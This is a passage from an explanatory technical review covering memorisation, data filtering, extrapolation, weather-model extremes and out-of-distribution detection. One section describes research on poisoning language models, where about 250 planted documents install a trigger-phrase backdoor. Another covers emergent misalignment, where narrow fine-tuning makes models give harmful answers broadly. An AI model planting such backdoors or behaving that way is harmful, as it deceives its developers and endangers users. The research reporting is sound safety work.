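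The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If a lone example's label is more likely to be right than any other, the learner should accept it, though the expected benefit is smaller. But in a well-populated subgroup, the learner can infer the right label from the other examples, and memorising a wrong one can do harm.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested whether memorising individual training images improves accuracy on test images. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, giving each network a random 70% of the training images. They then compared the networks trained with a given image to those trained without it, to estimate its effect on every test image. They found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image substantially raised accuracy on a particular test image. These pairs involved 888 test images, and for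 774 of those, only one training image had this effect.

Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the data, lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test images, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Part of the effect comes from how people assembled the dataset, since nearly all of the strongest pairs were duplicates or photographs from the same session. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker than these, and most of those showed similar objects in unrelated pictures.

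*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends this idea, arguing that memorised rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of their features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets, and that memorising can make a model worse when many labels are wrong.

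Differential privacy guarantees that no single training example can change the resulting model much, which largely prevents the model from memorising any one of them. Feldman cites results in which training with this guarantee reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on the more varied photographs of house numbers.

### What data cleaning removes

Developers of language models often use an outlier test to filter text before training. A small language model computes each document's perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or part of a word), and the filter discards documents that score high. Garbled text scores high, but so does a well-written page in a dialect that was rare in the small model's own training data. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that such filters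 effectively remove minority dialects and languages with little text online. It adds that filters trained on Wikipedia and similar sources favour writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* reports that masking as little as 0.2% of tokens, chosen for their high loss, suppressed the visible spikes, but the model then converged less well. High loss was a poor reason to discard these tokens, since some may have been rare and correct, and others may have been ones the network had not learned yet.

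Studies of whole filters disagree about how strict a filter should be. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared a pool of web text with five filtered versions and found that low-quality text did surprisingly little harm to training. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that German models did better after several passes through a small, strictly filtered set than after one pass through a larger, looser one. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) recommends using filters to remove bad data in bulk and advises against training on a tiny elite subset, because such subsets lack diversity.

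The K2-Horizon team kept most of its machine-written mathematics and code without checking it. A solution with a wrong answer may contain thousands of correct tokens, and the team treats the few wrong ones as ordinary noise. It did remove defects that spoil many tokens at once, such as endless repetition.

Filtering can make a model much worse on rare cases while barely changing its average score. In Feldman and Zhang's experiment, the score fell by almost 27 points on 9% of the test images, which lowered the overall score by only about 2.4 points. The same fall in a group that made up one image in 1,000 would lower the overall score by less than 0.03 points. That is roughly a tenth of the normal variation between runs, so a developer who looked only at the overall score would not notice the harm.

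### A few hundred poisoned documents

Keeping unusual data may also mean keeping harmful data. In a poisoning attack, an attacker plants documents in the training set to change how the model behaves. Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger training sets safer.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption on language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, and counted a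 rise of 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The result was similar for fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned ones an attack needed.

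A likely reason is that clean text hardly ever contains the trigger, so training on it barely changes what the model writes after the trigger. In this respect, the poisoned documents are much like the mistyped heater setting. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model must be trained on poisoned data for a certain number of steps before it learns the behaviour. In their tests, putting many poisoned examples in the same batch made each one less effective.

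The researchers planted simple behaviours, and their largest model was small by current standards. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors. They did not test whether the attacks would survive the safety training developers normally do before release.

### Narrow lessons with broad effects

A poisoned model misbehaves only when its input contains the trigger, but fine-tuning on a narrow set of odd examples can change a model's behaviour on subjects that never appeared in them. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned on code with security flaws gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called the effect emergent misalignment. Most of it disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The code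 had hardly changed, so the difference must have come from what the examples implied about the intentions of whoever wrote it.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Such rates depend heavily on which questions the researchers ask. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the effect appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, but that researchers still dispute why such narrow data has such broad consequences.

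Robust methods would not help here, because the examples in such a fine-tuning set all agree with one another. They are strange only compared with the much larger body of text the model first learned from.

One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens something the model had already learned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that fine-tuning on each of four unrelated kinds of bad data used the same pattern of internal activity, which was present before fine-tuning. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment varied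 greatly from question to question. They could use the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would be affected.

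## What a trained network outputs when the input is unlike its training data

A trained network produces an output for any input in the right format. A classifier trained on cats and dogs will return a probability of "cat" for a photograph of a bus, or for random noise. Training did nothing to make those outputs sensible, but researchers have found two patterns in them. Some networks give more and more extreme outputs as the input moves away from the training data, which can lead to bad decisions when something relies on those outputs. Others drift towards an output that hardly depends on the input.

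### Confidence that grows with distance

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network that combines these units with weighted sums is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region the score of every class is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

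*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this to show what happens when an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, which for an image means turning up the brightness. The point αx moves along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to a region it has left, and because there are finitely many regions, it must eventually enter one it never leaves. From there on, each class's score changes at a constant rate as α grows. Except in a few special directions, one class has a higher rate than all the others, and its lead grows without limit.

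A classifier turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function. For two classes this is

P(cat) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_cat − s_dog))

Suppose the cat score in the last region is 0.9α + 0.2 and the dog score is 0.4α + 0.5. The cat score minus the dog score is then 0.5α − 0.3.

| α | Lead of "cat" | Stated probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 67% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 10 | 4.7 | 99.1% |
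| 20 | 9.7 | 99.994% |

Brightening the picture added no evidence of a cat, yet the network's probability rose from not much above 50% to nearly 100%. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, only means the picture must be brighter before the same thing happens. With the scores divided by 10, the probability is 73% at α = 20 but above 99.99% again at α = 200.

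In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each score is a sum of terms that shrink towards zero as the input moves away from the training examples. Hein and colleagues proved that, far enough from those examples, such a network gives every class nearly the same probability.

Hein and colleagues also tested the argument on four ReLU classifiers by scaling up images of random noise until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the scaled images were invalid because they had pixels brighter than the maximum, and they note that the theorem does not directly apply to inputs with such a limit. But when they cut the pixels back to the allowed range, at least 98.7% of the images in each test still received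 a confidence above 95%.

Training can reduce the effect without removing it. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data, adjusted each one to make the network as confident as possible, and penalised that confidence. For CIFAR-10, the median scaling factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3. On real photographs of unfamiliar things, the benefit varied. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence fell from 80.0% to 26.3% on house numbers, but stayed at 76.4% on images from CIFAR-100, which look much more like its training data.

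### A drift towards one answer

Unfamiliar photographs usually lower a classifier's confidence, even in the experiments of Hein and colleagues. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 94.9% on its own test images and 80.0% on house numbers. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, argue that this belongs to a wider pattern. As inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs tend to move towards the optimal constant solution, which is the best single answer for someone who has to guess without seeing the input:

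f* = the constant f that minimises (1/n) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

When an input is unlike its training data, a network trained with squared error tends to drift towards the mean of the training outputs. A classifier's probabilities tend to drift towards the share of each class in the training data, so a network trained on 70% cats and 30% dogs would drift towards a 70% probability of "cat" for all images unlike those it was trained on.

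Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, with three loss functions. To measure how unusual a set of inputs was, they trained a simple second model to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the second model could do this, the closer the network's outputs generally came to the constant. Some of the networks predicted a mean and a standard deviation, and the standard deviation they predicted grew as the inputs became more unusual, which is evidence that the outputs were not merely shrinking towards zero.

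Each layer of a network multiplies its input by weights and adds constants called biases. Kang and colleagues propose that training makes the weights respond strongly to a fairly small set of patterns, those useful on the training data. In their account, an unfamiliar input contains less of these patterns, so it causes weaker activity, which fades further from layer to layer. By the last layers the biases supply most of the output, and in the networks the researchers examined, the biases alone gave roughly the optimal constant. In the cat and dog example, suppose the cat's lead is s + 0.85, where s comes from the image and 0.85 from the biases. A clear cat with s = 5 gets a cat probability of 99.7%. A strange image with s = 0.3 gets 76%, and one with s = 0 gets 70%, the share of cats in the training data.

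The researchers found exceptions to this drift toward a constant output. When they altered handwritten digits to mislead a classifier, the network's internal activity grew and its outputs moved away from the constant. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs drifted as expected when the faces were blurred, but it predicted higher and higher ages when the researchers scattered random bright and dark pixels over them. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A strange input can therefore happen to contain a lot of a pattern that the network relies on.

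The drift can also stop well before the output reaches the constant. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that output the constant would have a confidence of 10%. On noise images, the ordinary network of Hein and colleagues had an average confidence of 82.5%.

Whether the drift does harm depends on the constant that the outputs drift towards. Kang and colleagues set a task with ten classes in which a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and declining to answer scored 0. They trained one network to predict the reward for each choice. Random guessing earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so as the network's predictions drifted towards the average rewards, declining became its best option. It declined more often on images less like its training data. An ordinary classifier, whose training labels did not include declining, almost never declined. The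 drift thus gave the first network a cautious fallback for unfamiliar inputs without a separate detector for them.

### Which pattern to expect

The argument of Hein and colleagues assumes that the input can grow without limit, whereas the theory of Kang and colleagues covers inputs of limited size. Most of the test images Kang and colleagues used were unusual in kind, such as rotated digits, which are no brighter than upright ones. A sensor reading far above its usual range is therefore closer to the case Hein and colleagues describe, and a camera image of an unfamiliar object is closer to the one Kang and colleagues describe.

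The output also depends on whether the network uses layer normalisation, a step that shifts and rescales the activities in a layer so that they always have the same mean and spread. Activities of 1, 2 and 3 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do activities of 100, 200 and 300, so the step removes most of the information about overall size. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that for a broad class of networks without this step, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. They also proved that including the step just once, anywhere in the network, keeps the expected output within a finite bound whatever the training set. The proof is for infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, but small ReLU networks behaved the same way. Their outputs continued the trend at the edge of the training data without normalisation,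 but soon levelled off with it.

A bounded output can still be badly wrong. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, stress that a piecewise-linear network can only continue in a straight line, so it cannot follow a curve beyond its training data, however well it fits the curve within that data. Suppose a network has learned y = x² from examples between −1 and 4, and its last straight piece matches the curve's slope at 4, which is 8. At x = 10 it predicts 64 instead of 100, and at x = 20 it predicts 144 instead of 400. A network that levelled off near 16 would be even further off. If the true relation is a straight line, continuing the trend works well and levelling off gives wrong predictions.

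Gaps inside the training range can produce a third kind of behaviour. *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) describes 100 small networks that were trained only on inputs at 0 and 1 and differed only in their random starting weights. All of them did well at those two values, but in between, their outputs differed from one network to the next and followed neither a common trend nor a common constant.

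*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) corrects the earlier claim about which constant to expect from language models. It proposes that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions with the best blind guess for the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data, rather than for the data as a whole. If the answer was B for 60% of the fine-tuning questions the model knew nothing about, it should lean towards B on new questions it knows nothing about, even if B was rare elsewhere. Experiments on multiple-choice and trivia questions supported this. Developers can therefore change the model's default answer by relabelling the unfamiliar examples, which are a fairly small part of the data.

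### Storms taken out of the training data

Weather is a harder test than photographs with artificial noise, and the results matter more. The rarest events do the most damage, instruments record what actually happened, and learned models can be compared with strong physics-based forecasts, which calculate how air moves from equations that hold in violent storms as well as mild ones. A learned weather model is a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere on a global grid, predicts the state 6 or 12 hours later, and uses that prediction as its next input. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Tropical cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, so a model can have an excellent average score and still predict cyclones poorly.

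In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of the weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on all the data and another with all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point scale, removed. They then tested each version on category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the category 5 storms accurately. It did not extrapolate from the many weaker cyclones in its training data.

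In further versions they removed the strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. These models could still forecast category 5 storms in that basin with some skill, so what they had learned from strong storms in one ocean carried over to another. This is a little surprising because the inputs contain a lot of information about a storm's location. It suggests that a storm unlike any in the training data for its own region can still resemble training data from elsewhere.

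The versions shared a design and a loss function, so the missing storms probably explain the difference between them. The study tested only one model, though, and newer models have followed it.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Researchers can use record-breaking weather to test a model on unfamiliar conditions without removing anything from its training data, because a record is by definition outside what a place has experienced before. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared the physics-based high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with several learned models, including GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. The learned models match or beat the European forecast on many standard tests, but they had larger errors on record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast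 lengths.

The learned models also consistently forecast hot records as too cool and cold records as too warm, and the error grew with the margin by which the weather broke the previous record. They predicted too few records as well. This only partly resembles the drift that Kang and colleagues describe, because the forecasts still responded to the unusual conditions but fell short of the extreme value.

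Results for extremes in general are more mixed than results for records. A 2024 comparison by Olivetti and Messori, cited in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026), found learned models competitive on extreme events. The best model depended on the type of event, the region and how far ahead the forecast was made.

### Cyclones in the right place with winds too weak

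Chalumeau and colleagues tested newer models on 178 tropical cyclones. These models produce an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts that together show a range of possible outcomes. For the 2025 storms, the researchers compared two Google DeepMind models, FGN and GenCast, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, using 49 forecasts from each. They turned each storm's predicted positions into a map of probability density and checked how much density each ensemble had placed where the storm actually went.

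FGN beat the European physics-based ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms, and GenCast beat it on 78%. FGN's average lead over the ensemble was 0.93 on a logarithmic scale, so it typically placed about two and a half times as much probability density on the storm's true position. The gap was narrower for storms from 2021 to 2023. An earlier version of GenCast beat the ensemble on 68% of 106 storms, and FourCastNet 3, a successor to the model in the removal experiment, beat it on 58%.

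These scores cover only cases where the tracking software could find the storm in enough of the forecasts, which left out 12 of the 53 storms from 2025. The researchers also chose storms they knew had become cyclones, so the test did not penalise a model for predicting cyclones that never formed. Chalumeau and colleagues mention a different result from TCBench, a 2026 benchmark in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted cyclone tracks better than the learned ensembles it was compared with.

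The physics-based European ensemble predicted peak winds more accurately than FGN and GenCast. It stayed within 10% of the reference, while both learned ensembles made the peak winds too weak for much of the forecast period. The spread of the learned forecasts was also too narrow, and the true wind was too often stronger than in any of them. An emergency planner who treated the strongest of the 49 forecasts as a worst case would sometimes have underestimated the wind.

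The weak storms were otherwise realistic. In real cyclones, stronger winds go with lower central pressure. Chalumeau and colleagues found a rank correlation between the two of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 in the reference data. FGN was best at predicting where a storm's winds would be strongest when the researchers defined "strongest" relative to each model's own range of winds.

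A cyclone's position is probably easier to learn than its peak wind. The large-scale winds around a cyclone largely determine its track, and those winds may be ordinary even when the cyclone is unusual. Peak wind depends on a small, violent core, of which the training data has few examples.

### Why the peaks come out too low

The loss function, as well as a lack of examples, may make forecasts of extremes too weak. The best forecast under squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes, as it was for the thermometer. Suppose a cyclone is equally likely to hit town A or town B, with winds of 60 metres per second where it hits and 10 in the other town. A single forecast that minimises squared error gives 35 for both towns, which matches neither possible outcome. An ensemble can contain some forecasts with 60 at A and others with 60 at B. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi make single forecasts,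 so this averaging may explain some of their shortfall on records. Newer models that produce ensembles should be less affected.

FGN produces an ensemble, yet its winds were still too weak, so averaging cannot be the whole explanation. Another possible explanation is that its training data, ERA5, underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, so a model that learned perfectly from it would do the same. Developers had trained FGN and GenCast further on sharper data from the European Centre, but the range of winds in the storms they predicted stayed close to that of ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance does not prove that ERA5 is the cause. If it is, the models are repeating an error in their training data rather than failing to extrapolate, and better data would help more than a new design.

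The results conflict less when we consider how new each event was to the model. The cyclones of 2025 were new storms, but the training data still included a few of similar strength. The version of FourCastNet trained without any strong cyclones had no such examples, and it failed. A local temperature record is an intermediate case, because the same temperature may be common a thousand kilometres away, and the experiment with separate ocean basins suggests that a model can make some use of examples from other regions. None of the tests of FGN shows how it would handle a storm stronger than any in its training data.

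### A generator that made Harvey too wet

One recent model, StormGen, overshot instead. It takes the first hours of rain in a storm over southeast Texas and generates many ways the storm might continue (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026, *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*). Engineers need these scenarios because local records are short. When the American weather agency added Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, to its data, its estimate of the city's one-in-100-year daily rainfall rose by more than three inches.

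To test whether StormGen could go beyond its training data, the team withheld the 96 most extreme stretches of storm, including Harvey, judged by duration and peak rainfall together. The model then generated 32 continuations for each. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak rainfall. This share did not fall steadily as the storms became more severe.

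For Harvey, StormGen started from a single hour of rain and produced 64 continuations. In the reference data, an area of 546 square kilometres north of downtown Houston received an average of 168 millimetres over the next 24 hours. The median continuation had 268 millimetres there, about 60% more, and one in ten had more than about 460. The abstract describes this as successfully reconstructing the storm's extreme totals, which is generous because the reference figure was well below the middle of the continuations, though within their range. Tsao and colleagues acknowledge that StormGen tends to make storms too long and too wet.

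The test was also easier than a forecast in one important way, because users specify what kind of storm StormGen generates, and here the request was for an extreme one. StormGen did not have to predict from the state of the atmosphere that a weak storm would become violent, as FourCastNet had to. The reference rainfall also came from a weather model rather than directly from rain gauges. The manuscript seems to be at an early stage, since one of its later flood experiments uses altered historical storms in place of StormGen's output.

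### Forecasts that rank extremes correctly

A model can misjudge the size of an extreme and still identify which situation is more dangerous. Suppose three simulated summers peak at 30, 34 and 40 degrees, and a model forecasts 29, 31 and 34. Its errors grow as the peaks get hotter, but it still ranks the summers correctly.

In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model, and used it to study week-long heat waves over France and the American Midwest. PlaSim needs little enough computing power that they could run it 50,000 times, so they knew how often each heat wave should occur in its simulated climate. When the network generated 50,000 summers, it got the frequencies wrong even for heat waves that should occur about once a decade.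 For France, it was right about heat waves that should occur about once every 2,000 years, but only because its incorrect frequency curve happened to cross the correct one there.

They then used the network for a smaller task. The method starts 400 PlaSim simulations on 2 July. At set times, the network forecasts how hot each one will be at the start of August. The program copies the simulations that look most promising and stops the least promising ones. It tracks how much each copy should count so that it can still work out the true probabilities. PlaSim does all the simulating, and the network's forecasts only guide how the computing time is used.

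With those 400 simulations, the method gave accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as once in 50,000 years. An ordinary set of 400 was reliable only up to about once in 50 years. When the researchers instead chose simulations by how hot they already were, without the network, the method found no events hotter than those expected about once in 100 years, as if heat waves had an upper limit. For the rarest events, the network cut the computing needed by a factor of up to about 100. These results are for heat waves in PlaSim, and Lancelin and colleagues did not test how closely those match real heat waves.

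## Detecting an unfamiliar input and deciding what to do

Engineers often add a detector to a trained network to tell unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. The detector scores each input and flags it when the score crosses a threshold.

Researchers usually report a detector's quality in one of two ways. One is to set the threshold so that 5% of familiar inputs cause false alarms, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector misses. The other is to report the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

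### What the scores measure

The simplest score is the highest class probability, and the detector raises an alarm when it is low. This probability depends only on the differences between the class scores. The energy score also uses their overall level:

E(x) = log Σ exp(s_k)

where s_k is the network's score for class k. Class scores of 8, 2 and 1 give a highest probability of 99.7%, and so do scores of 3, −3 and −4. The energy score is about 8 for the first input and 3 for the second, so the second looks less familiar.

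Both methods fail when uncertainty about the label does not reflect how unfamiliar the input is. The highest class probability for a photograph of two known objects may be low even though the photograph is familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of only around 0.6 for separating such photographs from photographs of unknown classes. On pictures of striped textures, which belonged to no known class, the scores did no better than guessing. At a 5% false alarm rate, scores of this type missed an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar images across 14 networks. Extreme inputs can also get a high energy score, because many networks' class scores grow with distance from the training data.

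These scores can fail completely outside classification. *CURE-OOD* (2026) tested them on models that predict patients' survival, whose raw outputs do not measure confidence in a class. After a change in how hospitals acquired the data, unfamiliar cases tended to get higher outputs than familiar ones, the reverse of what happens in ordinary classification.

A third method looks inside the network. The last layer but one turns each input into a list of numbers called features, and the Mahalanobis distance measures how far these lie from the nearest class:

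d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is the list of features, μ_c is the average list for class c, and Σ describes how the features vary within classes. A deviation adds more to the distance when it is in a feature that varies little among familiar inputs. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the distance for the first and 25 for the second.

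The distance can't identify an unfamiliar input if the network never learned a feature that sets that input apart. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped and the AUROC was 0.537. Even when the network has learned the right features, irrelevant ones can obscure them. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the researchers needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and directions that helped with one set made detection worse on others.

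Another method trains several models and measures their disagreement. If H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, then

H(average prediction) = average H(each prediction) + disagreement

If two models each give 50% to "cat" and 50% to "dog", their average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and none of it comes from disagreement between them. If one is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog", the average prediction is the same, but all of the entropy comes from disagreement. Measuring disagreement can therefore separate an ambiguous photograph from one that the training data did not prepare the models for.

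However, models trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that more training data makes the models that fit it more alike, so they disagree less even on inputs that are just as unfamiliar. In their experiment with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), groups of models often give better-calibrated probabilities when the data changes moderately, but can still be confidently wrong about very different inputs.

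### Why a generative model can prefer foreign images

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, so it seems well suited to detecting unfamiliar ones. It assigns each image a probability density, and a detector could reject images with low density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether a model assigns lower density to unfamiliar images. They used Glow, which computes the density exactly, and trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They then gave it photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers averaged 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher density. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, and a typical house number had a density around 2^3,300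 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. The familiar images had the lower densities, so a detector that rejected low-density inputs would have rejected them first.

Two other types of generative model gave the same result, and averaging five Glow models did not help. The reverse did not happen, as a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher density to CIFAR-10 images. Images of a single flat colour had the highest density of all.

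Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by saying that the house numbers "sit inside" the distribution of CIFAR-10. The two sets have similar average pixel values, but the variance of the house numbers is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, also raised their density. The mathematical argument is an approximation for a simplified version of Glow, but it agrees with these experiments.

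A model with 3,072 independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, shows how unfamiliar images can have a higher density than the model's own samples. The density is highest where every variable is zero, but the squares of the variables add up to about 3,072, so nearly every sample lies about 55 units from that point. If the variables of some unfamiliar images have mean 0 and a variance of only 0.25, those images lie about 28 units from it, where the model almost never produces a sample. Their average log density is still higher than that of the model's samples by 3,072 × (1 − 0.25)/2, or 1,152.

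A detector could instead test for typicality, rejecting images whose density is unusually high or unusually low. This would work in the example, but foreign images with the right variance would still pass. Li, Lu and colleagues warn that typicality has several definitions, that these can give very different results, and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

Their more basic objection is that the density of familiar data is only half of the calculation. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar are

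P(unfamiliar | x) / P(familiar | x) = [p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)] × prior odds

A generative model of familiar data estimates only p(x | familiar). For example, suppose familiar and unfamiliar data follow normal distributions with variance 1 and means of 0 and 2, respectively. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same density. But a value of 2 is about 7 times as likely under the unfamiliar distribution as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times less likely. Better modelling of the familiar data can't reveal this difference.

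### An unusual input and a wrong answer

An unusual photograph, such as one of a cat under green light, may still be easy to classify, and a classifier may mistake an ordinary photograph of a dog for a cat. Suppose a classifier receives 900 familiar photographs and 100 photographs of things it has no class for, and it gets 90 of the familiar ones wrong. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would reject the 100 and accept the 900, so 10% of the accepted answers would still be wrong.

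Li, Lu and colleagues argue that common detectors do not properly measure unfamiliarity. Distance in feature space measures how unusual the network's internal response is, and class probabilities measure uncertainty between known labels. They also question whether detection is always the right goal. If a hospital buys a new scanner, its doctors want the classifier to keep working on the new images, and an alarm on every scan would be useless. Outlier exposure, one way to improve detection, trains a network to make uncertain predictions on a collection of strange images. In the group's tests, it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered images that still belonged to known classes.

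*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned to detect unusual inputs were generally worse at detecting wrong answers. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) also found this conflict when they trained a network with CutMix, which mixes pieces of different training images. The network got better at detecting handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but its confidence became less useful for identifying its errors on familiar photographs.

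One recommended method uses two scores with separate thresholds, one for whether the input is familiar and one for whether the answer is likely to be right. The system accepts an answer only if it passes both tests. The method's evaluation counts as errors all accepted answers to unfamiliar inputs and all accepted wrong answers to familiar ones. Two scores gave more reliable classifiers than one, but the familiarity score added little when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones.

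A detector can also miss an error because the model responds too weakly to a change in its input. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) proves a condition under which this happens in models that predict the result of a control action, such as a turn of a steering wheel. In a simple case, each extra unit of control moves the real system by 1 unit but the model's prediction by only 0.1. After 5 extra units, the prediction is off by about 4.5 but only 0.5 from a familiar state. A detector that checks whether the predicted state looks familiar may therefore miss the error.

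### What no detector can learn

Better methods may eliminate some of these failures, but others follow from the problem itself. In their 2022 paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues asked when a learner trained only on familiar examples can approach the best possible detector as its training set grows. The learner must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data in a specified collection, whatever share of later inputs is unfamiliar.

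They proved that no algorithm can do this if the collection includes every possible combination, except in trivial cases. The difficulty arises when the same input could come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar distribution. Suppose an input is three times as likely under the unfamiliar one. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, this one has a 25% chance of being unfamiliar, and if half are, the chance is 75%. The best verdict differs between the two cases, but the familiar training examples are the same in both.

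Even when unfamiliar inputs don't overlap with familiar ones, detection may not be learnable, because the unfamiliar inputs may lie anywhere the training examples don't. For standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues proved that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but the number of possible CIFAR-sized images has about 7,400 digits, so meeting it is little help in practice.

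They obtained better results for gross novelty, where unfamiliar inputs always lie at least some fixed distance from familiar ones. A detector that uses the distance to the nearest training examples can then succeed under fairly mild conditions. For subtle novelty, where the two may overlap, detection may be impossible to learn, and they left the general question open.

The impossibility theorems depend on a strict definition of success. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguish uniform learnability, where one size of training set must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where harder cases may need more examples. Several cases that are impossible under the uniform definition become possible under the weaker, non-uniform one. The theorems therefore rule out a universal detector with a guarantee,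 but a detector designed for a particular kind of novelty can still work well.

### Gross and subtle novelty in current tests

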